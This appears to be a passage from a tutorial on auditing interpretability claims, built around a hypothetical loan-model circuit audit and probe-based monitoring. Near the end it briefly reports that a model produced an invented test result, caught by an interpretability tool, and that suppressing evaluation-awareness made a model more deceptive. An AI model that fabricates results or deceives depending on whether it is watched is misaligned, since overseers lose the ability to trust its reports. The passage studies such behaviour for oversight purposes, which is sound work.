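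A lender that gives a reason for refusing a loan is claiming that something contributed to the decision, and it can support that claim without a complete circuit. A lender that promises not to consider an applicant's neighbourhood makes a much stronger claim, because it has to rule out every route by which the neighbourhood could affect the decision. A demand for "an explanation" doesn't distinguish between these claims. Suzuki and Wang, whose inequality limits how short a completely faithful explanation can be, recommend that regulators assume explanations will always be incomplete.

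### A checklist for circuit claims

Lan and colleagues propose a way to audit interpretability research. They start from two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Stander and colleagues in 2024, that gave conflicting accounts of how networks combine permutations. Wu and colleagues later found that each account was partly right, but differences in method had made the two hard to compare.

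Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and failed experiments at any time, and turn what they learn into guidelines. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn people following the claim if any of these turned out to be wrong.

An invented study shows why an audit needs to check the choice of metric. The study concerns a model that reads patients' symptoms and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. It identifies important components by activation patching, which copies a component's activation from a run on the original text into a run on an altered text. The auditors approve of the altered texts and reproduce the main plots, then notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". When they instead measure the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non urgent",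 several of the supposedly important components have almost no effect.

A label's probability and the logit difference between labels can give different results because a component may shift probability from irrelevant words to both labels. Suppose "urgent" and "non urgent" each start with a probability of 20%, and other words share the remaining 60%. If patching a component raises both labels to 40%, the probability of "urgent" has doubled. But the logit difference is zero before and after, so the component doesn't help the model choose between the labels.

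For claims about minimal circuits, Lan and colleagues built a tool that has a language model read a written explanation and look for evidence on ten points. These include whether the circuit is sufficient, whether its parts are necessary, and whether the researchers tested it on held-out data and against null baselines. In their worked example, a toy explanation of the IOI circuit passes eight of the ten. It fails because it doesn't report

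- whether the same circuit appears with different random seeds;
- what happens when greedy pruning reaches a tie.

A tie occurs when removing either of two parts would do equally little harm. The search has to remove one first, and the other may then become essential. An arbitrary choice can therefore decide which part ends up in the "minimal" circuit, so that circuit may not be unique.

The tool checks the write-up rather than the model, so a pass on a point means the researchers describe evidence on it, though they could still have made a mistake in collecting that evidence. Completeness is not one of the ten points, so an explanation could pass all of them even if nobody had tested the rest of the model.

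The broader guidelines come closer with a test called localization, in which changes outside the circuit shouldn't reproduce the effect of changes inside it. But an IOI circuit that omits the backup name movers could pass this test, because changing the backups has little effect while the regular name movers work. The formal condition for minimality is also fairly weak, since it amounts to local minimality.

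Lan and colleagues write that the guidelines they propose should not serve as "definitive checklists of correctness", and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They think researchers should test and refine an auditing system in practice before anyone relies on it. They also consider the objection that the field is too young to standardize. They reply that guidelines should set only minimum requirements and stay open to revision, and that waiting would leave a larger and more varied body of research to organize later.

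### A hypothetical audit with a 60% circuit

This audit and its numbers are hypothetical. A bank uses a language model to read loan applications and answer "approve" or "refuse". The bank says that the model approves an application if monthly income is at least three times monthly repayments, and that the model ignores the applicant's neighbourhood. The bank's evidence is a circuit that contains 60% of the model's edges and recovers 95% of the gap between the logits for the two answers.

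The auditor repeats the bank's test and adds several others, using 2,000 applications of which the model approves half.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the circuit | 240,000 of 400,000 edges, in a graph with separate query, key and value inputs for each head |
| Faithfulness, with other edges carrying signals from another application | 70% with 5% of the edges, 85% with 20%, and 95% with 60% |
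| Random circuits with 60% of the edges | 10% faithful on average |
| The other 40% of the edges alone | Same decision as the model on 55% of applications |
| A second search with a new random seed | Another 60% circuit, also 95% faithful, with a 50% overlap |
| The bank's rule | Matches 92% of the model's decisions |
| Changing only the neighbourhood | Changes 3% of the full model's decisions and 0.2% of the circuit's |
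| People predicting decisions on 200 new applications | 88% right with the bank's description, 76% right after seeing only past decisions |

On the view that the smallest faithful circuit explains best, the auditor can conclude that these 240,000 edges are enough to recover 95% of the gap on these applications, but not that the model needs that many. The circuit's size alone doesn't disqualify it. The auditor should ask for a better search, since Wu and Barez found much smaller circuits that way.

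The circuit does less well when judged by description length. Listing its edges takes about 388,000 bits, only 3% less than marking every edge in the graph as in or out. A circuit with 1% of the edges would take about 32,000 bits to list. Listing all 2,000 decisions takes 2,000 bits, while describing them with the bank's rule takes about 1,440. The rule's 80 characters take 640 bits, and identifying the 8% of decisions it gets wrong takes about 800 more. The auditor can conclude that the decisions have a simple regularity, but not that the circuit computes it.

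On the proof view, the circuit contributes almost nothing, because running it in place of the model would save at most about 40% of the work, and a proof would also have to bound the effect of the omitted edges. The rule could help more. If only income and repayments mattered, a verifier could check each pair of values once instead of every possible application. But the proof would have to bound the influence of everything else in the application, including the neighbourhood. Without that bound, the auditor has no guarantee about untested applications.

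For causal abstraction, the auditor needs a further experiment. Suppose a linear map finds a direction that seems to represent whether the repayments are affordable. The auditor copies the value of this variable from one application to another, and in 90% of 1,000 swaps the rule correctly predicts whether the model's decision changes. This supports the bank's description of the algorithm, provided that the model's own connections carry the variable to the output. The circuit's size, 60% of the edges, doesn't affect this conclusion. The auditor should then keep the variable fixed and swap the activations that the algorithm leaves out. If the decision changes, the algorithm is incomplete.

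On the predictive view, the auditor can conclude that the bank's description is useful, because people who had read it were 12 percentage points more accurate at predicting the new decisions than people who hadn't. This conclusion holds only for applications like those in the test. The auditor could make the test harder by including unusual cases, such as applicants who are paid weekly or in another currency.

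None of the five views supports the bank's claim about neighbourhoods, and the auditor can refute it without any circuit. Changing only the neighbourhood alters 3% of the model's decisions. The same change alters almost none of the circuit's decisions, so most of the influence must depend on edges the bank left out. A circuit can recover 95% of the average gap and still omit the influence the audit is about.

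### What to report

In the hypothetical audit, the bank should identify the graph it used, because a circuit's share of the graph means little otherwise. It should also report the whole curve of circuit size against faithfulness, since a single score doesn't show how quickly the circuit grows as the target rises. Here, a twelfth as many edges are enough to recover 70% of the gap. Finally, the bank should say which ablation it used, because different replacement values can require different edges.

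The random baseline checks that the search worked, and it also accounts for circuit size. Random circuits become more faithful as they approach the size of the full model, and at 100% of the edges the chosen and random circuits are identical, so the difference between their scores is zero. Reporting this difference therefore gives a copy of the model no credit, without setting a maximum size. In the hypothetical audit the difference is 85 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the bank's choice of edges matters. Statistical tests like those Shi and colleagues developed can check whether such a difference is larger than chance would produce.

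The auditor also has to test the rest of the model in two ways. The first test runs it without the circuit to see whether it can still produce the behaviour. Here it agrees with the full model on 55% of decisions, barely better than guessing, which rules out a complete second circuit among those edges but not a smaller influence or a second circuit that shares edges with the first. The second test keeps the circuit's signals fixed and changes those in the rest of the model, for example by taking them from the same application with a different neighbourhood. If the decision changes, something outside the circuit affects it. An auditor who wants a guarantee would need a certificate like those in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, which nobody can yet produce for a large language model.

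Researchers should also report rival circuits and how much they overlap. Two random circuits that each contain 60% of the edges would share about 43% of their combined edges. The bank's two circuits share 50%, which is only slightly more than chance. The bank can say that either set of edges is enough, but it has no good reason to call one of them the mechanism.

Finally, an audit needs a description of what the parts do, because a list of 240,000 edges alone gives a reader nothing to check. It also needs a record of predictions that people made from the description on held-out cases, because a plausible description could fit only the cases its writers had already seen. The people making the predictions should write them down before seeing the model's answers, and the report should compare their predictions with those of people who didn't have the description.

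The evidence an audit needs depends on what it claims. To claim that a part contributes, researchers need to report the intervention, its effect, and the effect of similar interventions on other parts. To claim that a circuit suffices, they also need the graph, the curve and the random baseline. Only a claim that nothing else produces the behaviour requires the tests of the remainder and a serious search for rivals, and even then the evidence covers only the inputs and interventions they tried. For any of these claims, researchers should also report the model version and how they chose the examples.

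### Monitoring and editing without a full explanation

A large mechanism that nobody understands well can still be useful for catching or changing a behaviour. Even if the bank never finds a smaller circuit or a better description, it could train a probe on the model's activations to flag decisions that depend on the neighbourhood. Among 10,000 applications, there would be about 300 such decisions. If the probe caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 2% of the others, staff would review 464 applications and miss 30 of the 300. The bank can measure these error rates without knowing how the model makes its decisions.

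Anthropic's NLA is useful in much the same way. It drew attention to an invented test result, although nobody had traced the circuit that produced that result. A reviewer can treat the NLA's description as a reason to check the transcript for independent evidence.

Knowing roughly where a mechanism is can also help with editing. Lan and colleagues suggest that when medical guidelines change, developers who know the relevant circuit could retrain only that circuit instead of the whole model. The benefit shrinks as the circuit grows. A circuit with 60% of the edges narrows the search very little, and many of its edges probably serve other tasks that an edit could damage. In the Opus 4.7 experiment, suppressing representations of being evaluated also made the model more deceptive, so developers need to test an edit on other behaviours as well as the one they meant to change.

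Lan and colleagues argue that researchers who judge an intervention only by how well it steers a model still have to define "well" and check that the test cases resemble real use. A monitor can have an excellent record on familiar inputs and fail on new ones, as Huang and colleagues' probe did when the currency format changed. The bank wouldn't need to understand the circuit, but for as long as it used the model, it would have to keep checking its probe by changing the neighbourhood in a sample of new applications and running the model again.
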